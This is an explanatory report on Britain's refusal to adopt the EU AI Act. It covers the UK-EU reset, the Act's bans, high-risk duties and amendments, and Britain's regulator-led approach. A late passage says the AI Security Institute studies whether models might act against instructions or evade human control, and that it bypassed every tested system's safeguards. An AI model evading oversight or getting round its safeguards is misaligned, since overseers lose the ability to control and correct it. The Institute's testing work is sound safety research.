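# Britain's refusal to align with the EU AI Act

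## What did the British government say, and what was it answering?

In November 2026 the British government told Bloomberg that it had "no intention" of accommodating the EU AI Act as a condition for closer relations with the European Union. It said its approach to artificial intelligence would stay focused on UK priorities. The Act is the EU's general law on AI. Britain left the EU in 2020 and has no single AI law of its own. Since 2024 its Labour government has been rebuilding ties with the EU, and it has agreed to follow EU rules again in a few fields in return for a closer relationship.

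Only the words "no intention" are available as a direct quotation, so the exact wording of the rest of the statement can't be relied on. It is not clear on which day in November the government made the statement, who spoke for the government, what report or question from Bloomberg prompted it, or whether it came before or after the summit that British and EU leaders held in Brussels on 20 November.

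Whether the remark came before or after the summit would change its tone more than its content. Before the summit, it would have been a negotiating position, or at least a signal to people at home about what the prime minister would not offer in Brussels, while afterwards it would have been an interpretation of a text both sides had already agreed. In that text, quoted by Shepherd (2026) in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, the two sides promise to cooperate on science and technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". "Our" covers both parties, so Britain and the EU each keep the right to write their own technology rules. A British refusal to adopt the AI Act is consistent with that wording whichever came first.

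### Brexit, the Act and alignment

While Britain was a member of the EU, EU law applied there and overrode British law where the two conflicted. A majority voted to leave in a referendum in June 2016. Britain left on 31 January 2020 but generally had to follow EU law until a transition period ended on 31 December that year. Northern Ireland is a partial exception, because many EU rules on goods still apply there under the Windsor Framework. The AI Act came after Britain had left, so Britain had no vote on it.

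The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI. Apart from these bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as sifting job applicants, or as safety components in regulated products. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The EU has already amended the law once. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to delay and simplify parts of the Act, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

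Alignment means keeping a country's rules the same as the EU's, by choice or by agreement. A country can align once, by copying the rules as they stand on a given day, or dynamically, by committing to follow the EU's rules in a field as they change. If Britain had copied the AI Act in 2024 and stopped there, its law would still contain the original timetable, while businesses in the EU worked to the new one. Under dynamic alignment, it would also have had to adopt the 2026 changes, without a vote on either version. This lack of a vote is the usual objection to dynamic alignment. The arrangement is attractive because the EU can drop checks on British goods only if it trusts that British rules will stay in line with its own.

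### The reset, from Starmer to Burnham

"The reset" is the usual name for the Labour government's policy, since it took office in July 2024, of repairing relations with the EU. At first, Labour sought to add particular agreements to the two treaties that govern UK-EU relations after Brexit, the Withdrawal Agreement and the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, without rejoining anything. The first EU-UK summit, on 19 May 2025, set the agenda in a document called the Common Understanding. The major items were food and plant health, emissions trading and youth mobility. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) records that the leaders were still working through the agenda when they met again eighteen months later.

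Keir Starmer, the prime minister who began the reset, left office before it was finished. After heavy losses in the 2026 local elections, he gave a speech meant to save his position, promising to put Britain "at the heart of Europe". City AM's *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* reported the speech mainly as a threat to the country's AI companies. According to *Not even a new 'reset'* (2026), a post on the Open University blog The European Union and the UK, the EU paused the talks once it was clear he was leaving, since there was little point in striking deals with a departing leader. His successor, Andy Burnham, was by the post's count the seventh prime minister since the referendum.

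Burnham, who took over in the summer, is from the same party, so there was no election or new manifesto, but the tone became warmer. On 24 August his office said he had told António Costa, president of the European Council, that London should be bolder in seeking closer ties (The Straits Times, *PM Burnham says UK must be 'bolder' in seeking closer EU ties*, 2026). A month later he raised the possibility of Britain one day returning to the EU. It is doubtful that policy had moved as far as the language. Ten days after the call with Costa, *The European Union and the UK* judged that the little Burnham had said continued Starmer's approach of using the reset to secure some wins and limit the damage from new EU rules.

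The position that Bloomberg reported in November 2026 was nearly two years old. In January 2025 Feryal Clark, then minister for AI, said Britain should "do our own thing" in regulating powerful models, in an interview published as NBC Bay Area's *The UK wants to do its 'own thing' on AI regulation*. That July Peter Mandelson, the ambassador in Washington, was courting American technology companies and told a Bloomberg round table that Britain was already benefiting from not being bound by EU regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025). Clark and Mandelson were describing a Britain content to be outside the EU's rules, whereas the later statement came from a government that wanted to move closer to the EU and concerned what it would concede to do so.

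### Had Brussels asked?

To refuse something "as a condition" suggests that somebody had set one. There is no public evidence that the European Commission had.

The best evidence that the Commission had not publicly said what it would require of Britain is its press briefing of 1 October 2026, seven weeks before the summit. Balazs Ujvari, a spokesperson, said the two sides were working on three strands: food and plant health standards, the link between their emissions trading systems, and youth mobility. AI was not among them. He also said it was for the British government to set out how it wanted the relationship to develop, and that the EU was open to discussing any options it put forward. Anadolu Agency's *EU says UK remains close partner amid ongoing technical talks* reports both remarks.

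The summit seven weeks later supports the same conclusion. According to *FAQ* (Edwicker, 2026), a guide from Best for Britain, which campaigns for closer ties with the EU, the summit's main results were on Ujvari's three subjects. AI safety came up as one of several topics, along with digital wallets and quantum computing, that a planned UK-EU Digital Partnership could cover from 2027. The leaders had yet to settle how that partnership would work. In his own account of the day, *PM speech at UK-EU Summit* (2026), Burnham discussed food prices, energy, red tape, illegal migration and young people, but did not mention AI.

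This evidence is incomplete. Ujvari was describing the agenda agreed in May 2025, which would not include a condition attached to some deeper future arrangement. Negotiators also say things in private that spokespeople don't repeat. But British officials hostile to alignment had been talking to newspapers since the spring, and a demand from Brussels would have been their strongest story, yet no such story appeared. It seems more likely than not that the Commission had made no such request by November, though nobody outside the talks can be certain.

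Britain did quarrel with the EU that autumn over a different technology law with "AI" in its name, and the two disputes are easy to confuse. The EU was debating whether its planned Cloud and AI Development Act should reserve certain public contracts for European companies. Britain objected to the plan's requirement that suppliers be physically based in the EU and to its limits on who may own and control them, according to Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language *Велика Британія наполягає на виключенні з нових правил ЄС щодо технологічного суверенітету*. Britain wanted its cloud and telecoms companies to be able to compete for the contracts. The dispute did not concern whether it should adopt EU rules on AI at home.

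The pressure the November statement responded to is much easier to find in London. Chandler (2026), in *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules*, reported on 1 May that a government plan to adopt EU regulations had leaked to the press in April and that technology ministers had begun briefing against it, arguing that it could hold back British AI companies. City AM described months of resistance inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and repeated a comment to the *Financial Times* from a person briefed on the discussions, who called AI regulation "the biggest concern by far". Both accounts describe a plan for closer alignment in general and a department afraid that it would extend to AI. Neither shows that ministers had decided to adopt the AI Act.

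Burnham's talk of a possible return to the EU then reopened the question of alignment. Within a week, the columnist Wolfgang Munchau (2026) argued in *Rejoining the EU would throttle Britain's AI industry* that membership would bring the EU's regulatory regime with it and make much of the recent investment in British AI worthless. So by November, a reporter had reason to ask the government about alignment even without a demand from Brussels. Ministers were probably answering a British argument that had been running inside their own party since the spring.

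### What the refusal covers

The government rejected a specific deal, in which Britain would adopt the EU AI Act in return for closer relations with the EU. Several related arrangements remain possible.

Refusing to align with the Act does not rule out a British law that happens to resemble parts of it. If Parliament required the developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities, the result might look much like the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the government could still truthfully say that it had acted for its own reasons. In September a spokesperson left room for such a law, saying of Britain's current rules, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The government has since become less open to one. By 2 December it wanted an international agreement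 on safeguards before any dedicated law at home, and planned to pursue that agreement through its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. His objection applies to a British AI law whether or not it copies the Act, so it goes well beyond what the government had told Bloomberg.

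Cooperation is also unaffected, since two governments can test models together and share their findings while their laws on selling AI products stay quite different. Senior British diplomats said on 10 September that the government remained committed to deeper work with the EU on AI, above all on increasing Europe's computing power (Figueiredo, *UK diplomats back closer EU AI ties, urge more European computing power*, 2026). On 12 November, the same month as the refusal, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on areas including AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

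It is unclear from the government's known words whether it would count mutual recognition as "accommodating" the Act. Under mutual recognition, each side keeps its own rules but accepts the other's checks, so a British company could have its product assessed at home and sell it in the EU without a second assessment. Figueiredo reported that techUK, the industry's trade association, asked for something of this kind on the day the diplomats spoke, though only where the two sides' requirements were comparable. Britain would not be adopting the Act, but the EU would have little reason to accept British checks unless they tested for much the same things, and British requirements might come to follow the European ones over time.

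"Closer relations" is just as vague. It could mean the modest Digital Partnership, a place in the single market (the area in which goods, services, people and capital move under common EU rules), or full membership. Refusing the Act has no visible downside for Britain if it wants only a partnership, since the EU has offered one on terms that protect both sides' autonomy. But Britain could hardly keep refusing the Act if it joined the EU, because the Act is binding law in every member state. Burnham has raised the prospect of membership while his government has said it has "no intention" of aligning with the Act, and he can hold both positions only as long as membership remains a distant prospect.

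The statement, a comment to a news agency, is also not legally binding. No court would hold ministers to it, the EU cannot rely on it, and this government or the next could abandon it without a vote. Bringing the AI Act into British law, however, would need legislation, just as Burnham had to announce a bill for the following week to carry out what he had agreed at the summit on food standards and emissions trading. The refusal therefore depends on the government still wanting it, and on the embarrassment of being quoted if it changes its mind. The government's preferences can change quickly. In April the leaked plan was to adopt more EU rules, and the technology ministers were the ones resisting. Seven months later their view of the AI Act was the government's public line. Euronews' *Burnham drew a line under Brexit at the EU-UK summit* (2026) reported that Brussels was willing to explore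 still closer ties and had left it to Burnham to say how far he wanted to go.

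## What would following the EU AI Act require of Britain?

The EU AI Act has 113 articles in thirteen chapters and, since July 2026, fourteen annexes. Very little of it applies to most AI software, because the Act classifies systems by what people use them for and places few requirements on most uses. To match the Act, Britain would also need authorities, assessment bodies and courts to apply it, which would be harder than copying the text.

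### What counts as AI, and which uses are illegal

The Act's main rules apply to any "AI system", a term defined in full in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. In short, it means software or a machine with some autonomy that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, text, a picture, advice or a decision. A program that worked out from past hiring decisions which CVs to prefer meets this test, even if it learns nothing more after it is sold, but a payroll program that only applies rules its programmers wrote does not. The Act exempts systems used purely for military, defence or national security purposes and those built solely for scientific research. It covers foreign companies that sell into the EU.

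Article 5 lists the practices that are illegal outright. Eight have been on the list since the Act began to apply:

- manipulating people so that they do themselves or others serious harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to the same end
- "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database
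- reading emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce someone's race, politics, religion or sexuality
- live facial recognition by police in public places, outside a few situations such as a search for a missing person

Of these rules, the limits on live facial recognition would probably cause the most trouble in Britain, where police forces already use it. They could continue only in the situations the Act permits, and normally only after a court or an independent authority had approved each use.

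The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that the EU adopted in the summer (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers systems that make realistic sexual or nude images of an identifiable person without consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A maker breaks the law if the system's purpose is to produce such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them from the system and it has no reasonable safeguards to prevent this. An ordinary image generator with adequate filters therefore stays legal, and if someone misuses it, that person commits the offence, not the maker.

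### The two routes to high-risk status

One category of high-risk AI covers any system that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that already needs an outside check under one of the EU product safety laws in Annex I. Eleven laws remain in the main part of that annex, covering goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The laws on cars, aircraft and now machinery are in a separate part. Makers of these products mostly follow their own sector's rules, which the EU is to rewrite to include the Act's requirements.

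The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A system on this list can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or checks work that people have already done, unless it profiles individuals. A maker that relies on this exemption must write down its reasoning before selling the system, and must also register it, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* sets out.

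Article 50 adds lighter transparency duties, which apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Makers of chatbots must let people know that they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Makers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one, and an organisation that uses emotion recognition where it is still legal must tell the people exposed to it.

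### One product, from design to sale and after

If a company sells software that reads CVs and gives employers a ranked shortlist, the Act calls the company the "provider" and the employer the "deployer", and divides the duties between them. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies a nearly identical product as high-risk. That product is a matching tool that produces scores or a "top 5", which is a main input to recruiters' decisions even if they are free to override it. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports the same reasoning in the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a system whose output heavily influences who advances is still high-risk when a human formally decides. Software that only schedules interviews or confirms that a lawyer is on the bar's register is not high-risk, and neither is a tool that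 helps candidates polish their own CVs.

The company begins with risk management. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires it to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under both proper use and foreseeable misuse, act against them, and revisit this work as evidence comes in from customers. For a CV ranker, the obvious risk is that it marks down women or disabled people because past recruiters did. A foreseeable misuse is that an employer interviews the top five candidates and never opens the other files. Before sale, the company must test the product against metrics and thresholds set in advance, such as the largest gap it will tolerate between the shortlisting rates of men and women. The Act doesn't specify a number for these thresholds. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", which the company judges first,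 though a regulator may later disagree. The company must also consider people under 18, which matters here because the Commission counts the recruitment of apprentices as a high-risk use.

Article 10 also requires training, validation and test data that suit the system's purpose. CMS, another law firm, lists relevance and sufficient representativeness among the criteria. Records from one firm's London office would be a poor basis for ranking warehouse workers in Poland. To check whether the software disadvantages an ethnic group, the company may need to know which applicants belong to it, and EU data protection law treats that information as especially sensitive. Article 4a now lets the company use it for this purpose if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, provided nobody else gets access and the company deletes it after correcting the bias.

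The company must then write technical documentation, detailed enough for an authority to check the product against the law, and keep it for ten years. Small companies may use a simplified form. The software has to record events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct how it ranked a particular applicant, and the company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The company must also give employers instructions that explain what the product is for and where it performs badly.

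To allow human oversight, the maker must design the product so that a recruiter can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and disregard or reverse its ranking. The employer must assign that oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. It is doubtful whether this works in an office with 2,000 applications and one recruiter, though the Act does require makers to keep people alert to their tendency to trust the machine.

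Accuracy is harder to define for this product than for most, because there is no true ranking of applicants to compare its results with. If the company measures accuracy by agreement with experienced recruiters, software that reproduces their prejudices could score well. Article 15 lets the company choose the measure but requires it to declare the results in the instructions. The article also requires the product to withstand errors and attacks.

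Before the product can be sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements. Makers of employment software do this assessment themselves. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that can require an outside assessor. The company also needs a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for keeping its products compliant. It must sign an EU declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product and enter it in an EU database, as listed in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. No official therefore has to examine the software before employers start using it, and most of the protection depends on companies completing the paperwork honestly and on the risk of a later inspection.

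After the sale, the company has to collect evidence on how the product performs, correct faults, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a ranker could count even if nobody was physically hurt. If the product is substantially modified, it needs a new conformity assessment.

Employers must also follow the instructions for a high-risk system and, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, tell workers and their representatives before bringing it into the workplace. They must tell applicants too, according to Taylor Wessing's summary of the same article. Public bodies, but not ordinary private employers, would also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A rejected applicant may ask the employer to explain what part the software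 played and may complain to a regulator.

All of these requirements will apply to makers of such software from 2 December 2027. A maker may keep selling versions already on the market by then until it significantly changes their design.

### General-purpose models

Chapter V of the Act covers the general-purpose models that AI products are built on. Article 53 requires the developer of such a model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, publish a summary of the content it was trained on, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is among the most powerful.

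The copyright duty would be especially hard for Britain to adopt. EU law lets companies copy published works to mine them for data unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse, and a developer's policy has to explain how it finds and respects those reservations. The rule comes from a 2019 directive that Britain never implemented, so a British version of Article 53 would refer to an opt-out system that does not exist in British law. Parliament would have to settle the dispute between AI companies and the creative industries first, or accept a duty that required little of developers.

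Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Agent Liability EU gives the same threshold in its guide to the Act's definitions. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would reach it in about twelve days. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it thinks dangerous. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, test the model by attacking it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. AI Governance Handbook describes both the code and the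 duties.

### Fines

The size of the fine depends on the rule. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the ceilings:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to the authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
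| Duties of general-purpose model developers | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. If the maker of the CV ranker had a turnover of €1 billion, it could be fined up to €30 million for skipping its risk management. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, except in cases involving banned practices.

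### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The European Parliament had voted for it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its best-known effect is to delay the high-risk rules, by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

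| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first eight bans, and a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, rules on assessment bodies, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 on openness, most remaining rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans, and marking of output from generators that were on sale before August 2026 |
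| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025 must comply, and each member state must have a supervised test scheme running |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems that public authorities acquired before the rules began must comply |

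The delay arose because the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Makers of these systems are supposed to be able to follow the standards, which are technical documents that turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures an engineer can carry out. A company that follows them is legally presumed to have complied. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation. Several member states were also late in setting up their authorities.

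The law scholar Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real, and that they only gave Brussels more time while leaving its excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. This is nearly right for the CV ranker. Every duty described above survived, with somewhat easier paperwork for smaller firms and wider permission to use sensitive data to counter bias. Elsewhere the Omnibus did change the substance. A machine-tool maker now deals mainly with machinery law. Software that merely makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would put people in danger. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify the cases where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the Act need not apply as well. Firms that make "nudification" apps face more legal restrictions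 than they did in the spring.

### The AI Office begins enforcement

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is solely responsible for policing general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave it sole charge of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of most systems built by the same company as their underlying model, such as the big AI companies' chatbots. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including a CV ranker that a small firm builds on another company's model.

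The Office has held its main enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, including the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. For the systems it supervises, it can demand documents and access, enter business premises in the EU, seal records, accept a company's promises and make them binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. It must set out preliminary findings and let the company see the file before it can find a breach, so a quick fine is unlikely. If it finds a breach, it must publish the decision and name the company.

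The Office is also limited in what it can enforce so far. The bans, the transparency duty and the model rules apply now, but the high-risk requirements do not. General-purpose models also have no harmonised standards. The European Parliament's researchers found that the Commission had not requested any by October and was pointing developers to the code of practice, which carries no presumption of compliance. The Office may also lack money and staff. The Omnibus states twice that the Office should have adequate resources, which suggests that legislators were not confident it would get them.

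### What Britain would have to build

The Act binds companies in member states directly, without a national law to repeat it. Britain would need a statute, and copying the regulation word for word would not produce a workable one, because the text relies heavily on other EU laws. It takes its definition of child abuse material from one directive, its inspectors' powers from a regulation on product surveillance, and the term "very large online platform" from the Digital Services Act. Annex I is almost entirely a list of EU product laws. The drafters would have to find a British equivalent for each reference, write one, or give legal force to the EU original. This would be fairly easy for data protection, because Britain's law descends from the EU's, but harder for copyright.

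The statute would also have to name the regulators. Every EU member state must have a market surveillance authority, which takes complaints, inspects products and can order them off the market, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside assessors. It also needs a single contact point and a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies can try out new systems under supervision. Britain could create one AI regulator or divide the work among existing ones. Dividing it would be difficult for a product like the CV ranker, which raises questions of discrimination, data protection and employment at once, and one regulator would have to take the lead. The EU says it postponed the high-risk rules partly because member states were late in setting up their authorities.

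No EU country supervises general-purpose models itself, so Britain would have no national authority to copy. It could give the task to a British body, with lawyers and investigators as well as people able to test a frontier model, or it could try to have the AI Office's findings recognised in Britain. A second full supervisor would cost more and might reach different conclusions about the same model from the same evidence. Relying on the AI Office would be cheap, but it would give an EU body control of the part of AI policy in which Britain has invested most of its expertise.

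The outside assessors, which the EU calls notified bodies, matter most for products such as medical devices. Britain has assessment bodies for many of these goods under its own product law and could extend their remit to AI. Under the Omnibus, EU bodies that already check such products may assess the AI in them for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028 and show competence in the relevant technology. Britain could set the same test, but its certificates would not automatically be valid in the EU. Article 39 allows assessors from outside the EU to do the work of a notified body only where the EU has made an agreement with their country. Without one, British exporters would still have to pay for a second check.

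Britain is already closest to the EU on standards. The British Standards Institution remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, helps draft their standards, and publishes them as British ones. But the standards lack the legal effect in Britain that they have in the EU, where complying with one brings a presumption of conformity once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. British ministers would have to decide to give them the same status. Britain would also face the EU's delay in producing standards. If it had applied the high-risk rules in 2026, its companies would have had almost no standards to work from.

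### Who decides what the words mean

Reasonable people could interpret much of the Act differently. For example, they could disagree about what counts as "sufficiently representative", or when an update to the CV ranker becomes a "significant" change in its design. In the EU, the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. National courts can ask it for a ruling, and under the Omnibus only the Court may review the legality of the AI Office's decisions or reduce the Office's fines.

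Britain would have three options for deciding how to interpret the rules it copied. It could leave interpretation entirely to its own courts, which is simplest and keeps control at home, but British and EU courts might then come to read the same text differently. Parliament could tell judges to take account of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice without being bound by them. Or Britain could accept that Court's view of EU law as final, probably through an arbitration panel that refers questions to it. Either of the first two options would suit a government that simply thought the Act was good law. A government that wanted the EU to waive checks on British products would find the third hard to avoid, because a promise to apply the same rules is of little value to the EU if Britain can decide what they mean.

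### Copying the Act or keeping up with it

Copying the Act once would be a large but finite project. Parliament would pass the statute, the regulators would open, and Britain could then change whatever it disliked, because it would have no obligation to the EU. But the British and EU texts would start to diverge almost at once, only partly because of full-scale amendments like the Omnibus.

The Commission can alter important parts of the Act by itself, including the list of high-risk uses, which it reviews every year, and the threshold for systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). It makes these changes by "delegated act", a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Britain has no seat in either. If the Commission raised the compute threshold, a model might escape the strict rules in the EU but remain under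 them in Britain until Britain updated its own threshold.

The standards and guidelines that accompany the Act change more quickly than the Act itself. The Commission's examples of high-risk recruitment software are not exhaustive, and DLA Piper notes that they may change over time. A scheduling tool that isn't considered high-risk today could be considered high-risk under a revised guideline, without any amendment to the Act.

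To follow all this, Britain would need Whitehall officials to track each change, powers for ministers to adopt most changes by regulation, and some way for MPs to object before they took effect. It would also want to see drafts early and be heard in the Commission's expert groups, since that is about as much influence as a country without a vote can hope for. Deadlines would be tight. The EU published the ban on nudification systems on 24 July 2026 and applied it from 2 December, which would have given Britain a little over four months, including the summer recess, to ban them too.

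## What rules does Britain have for AI, and does it plan more?

A company that sells CV-ranking software only to employers in Great Britain needs no conformity assessment or CE mark, and doesn't have to register the product in a public database. It still has to obey data protection law, and employers who use the product have to obey equality law. In practice, an approach "focused on UK priorities" mostly means that Britain applies its existing laws to AI, leaves enforcement to each field's regulator, and passes new laws when a particular harm becomes hard to ignore. Britain has no dedicated rules for the most powerful models, but a government institute tests them before release if their developers agree.

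### Five principles without a statute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out this approach in March 2023, in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI should work reliably, and organisations should keep managing its risks after they start using it.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and broadly how the system reaches its results.
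- **Fairness:** AI should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who is answerable for a system.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should have a way to challenge a harmful result.

Much of the EU AI Act has the same aims, but the British principles are not law. A company can't be fined for ignoring them, only for breaking a law that a regulator enforces. In the white paper, the government expected Parliament to eventually require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, but no government has introduced that duty. In February 2024 the Conservatives instead asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI and offered £10 million to build up their expertise.

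Ministers argued that a medical scanner and a credit-scoring model have little in common, that existing regulators understand their own fields best, and that a general statute would soon be out of date. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules before they started, which gives this argument some support. The weakness of the British approach is that a regulator can act only within its remit. No single regulator is in overall charge of recruitment software, for example. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) deals with personal data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination, and employment tribunals decide individual claims.

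### How older laws apply to AI

Data protection law covers the CV ranker because a CV is personal data. The company and the employer need a lawful reason to use it, may collect only what they need, and must tell applicants what they are doing. If software alone makes a significant decision about someone, that person can contest it and ask for a human to review it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on such decisions but kept these safeguards. The safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, but the EU's high-risk rules still can.

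The Equality Act 2010 prohibits selection criteria that put a protected group, such as women or disabled people, at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. This applies whether a manager or a computer uses the criteria, but someone has to notice the problem and bring a claim. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost access to the Uber Eats app after its facial recognition checks failed to match him to his photograph. The equality commission and his union paid for his case, and Uber settled it in 2024. Manjang knew that a facial check had caused the problem, whereas a job applicant whom a program ranks low will usually not know why.

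The ICO audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools like the CV ranker and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names, or gathered far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part.

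These audits are good evidence that Britain can deal with some of the risks the AI Act covers without copying it. The ICO found the kind of problem that the Act's rules on data and bias are meant to prevent, three years before those rules will apply to recruitment. However, the ICO relied on voluntary audits rather than using its power to compel them, and the suppliers with the worst products had the least reason to take part.

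Other fields have their own arrangements:

| Field | Main law and regulator | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Medical Devices Regulations 2002; Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Software intended to diagnose or treat illness is a device. Above the lowest risk class, an outside body must assess it before sale. |
| Finance | Financial Conduct Authority rules | There are no separate AI rules. Firms must aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and named senior managers are accountable for failures. |
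| Consumer goods | General Product Safety Regulations 2005; Office for Product Safety and Standards | Makers may sell only safe products, including those that contain AI. The law fits software sold on its own badly. |
| Online services | Online Safety Act 2023; Ofcom | Platforms and search engines must tackle illegal content, including content made with AI. |

Online safety law is an example of how this system develops, since Parliament had to close a gap in it after a scandal over a chatbot. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after users used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, but a chatbot that talks privately to one person can fall outside it. In May a minister told the Commons that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act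 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content, according to Westminster Brief. Britain has also acted against non-consensual AI-made intimate images, the abuse behind one of the EU's new bans, without adopting any part of the AI Act.

### Testing by invitation

None of these regulators is responsible for general-purpose models themselves. The body that knows most about them is the AI Security Institute, which Sunak's government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and Labour renamed in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 12 October 2026.

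The Institute gives a model difficult tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or solving a laboratory problem that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff also try to get around the model's safeguards, and study whether the model might act against its instructions or evade human control. Its first public survey drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although some models took its experts much longer than before. Constantin reported that the Institute more recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

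All this depends on developers' cooperation, because the Institute is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand a model before release, delay its launch or fine its developer. It can test a product after its public release, but by then people may already be using a dangerous ability. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses.

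In September 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, declined to let the Institute test its latest model before release, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026). MPs then summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on 13 October to ask whether independent testing before release should be compulsory.
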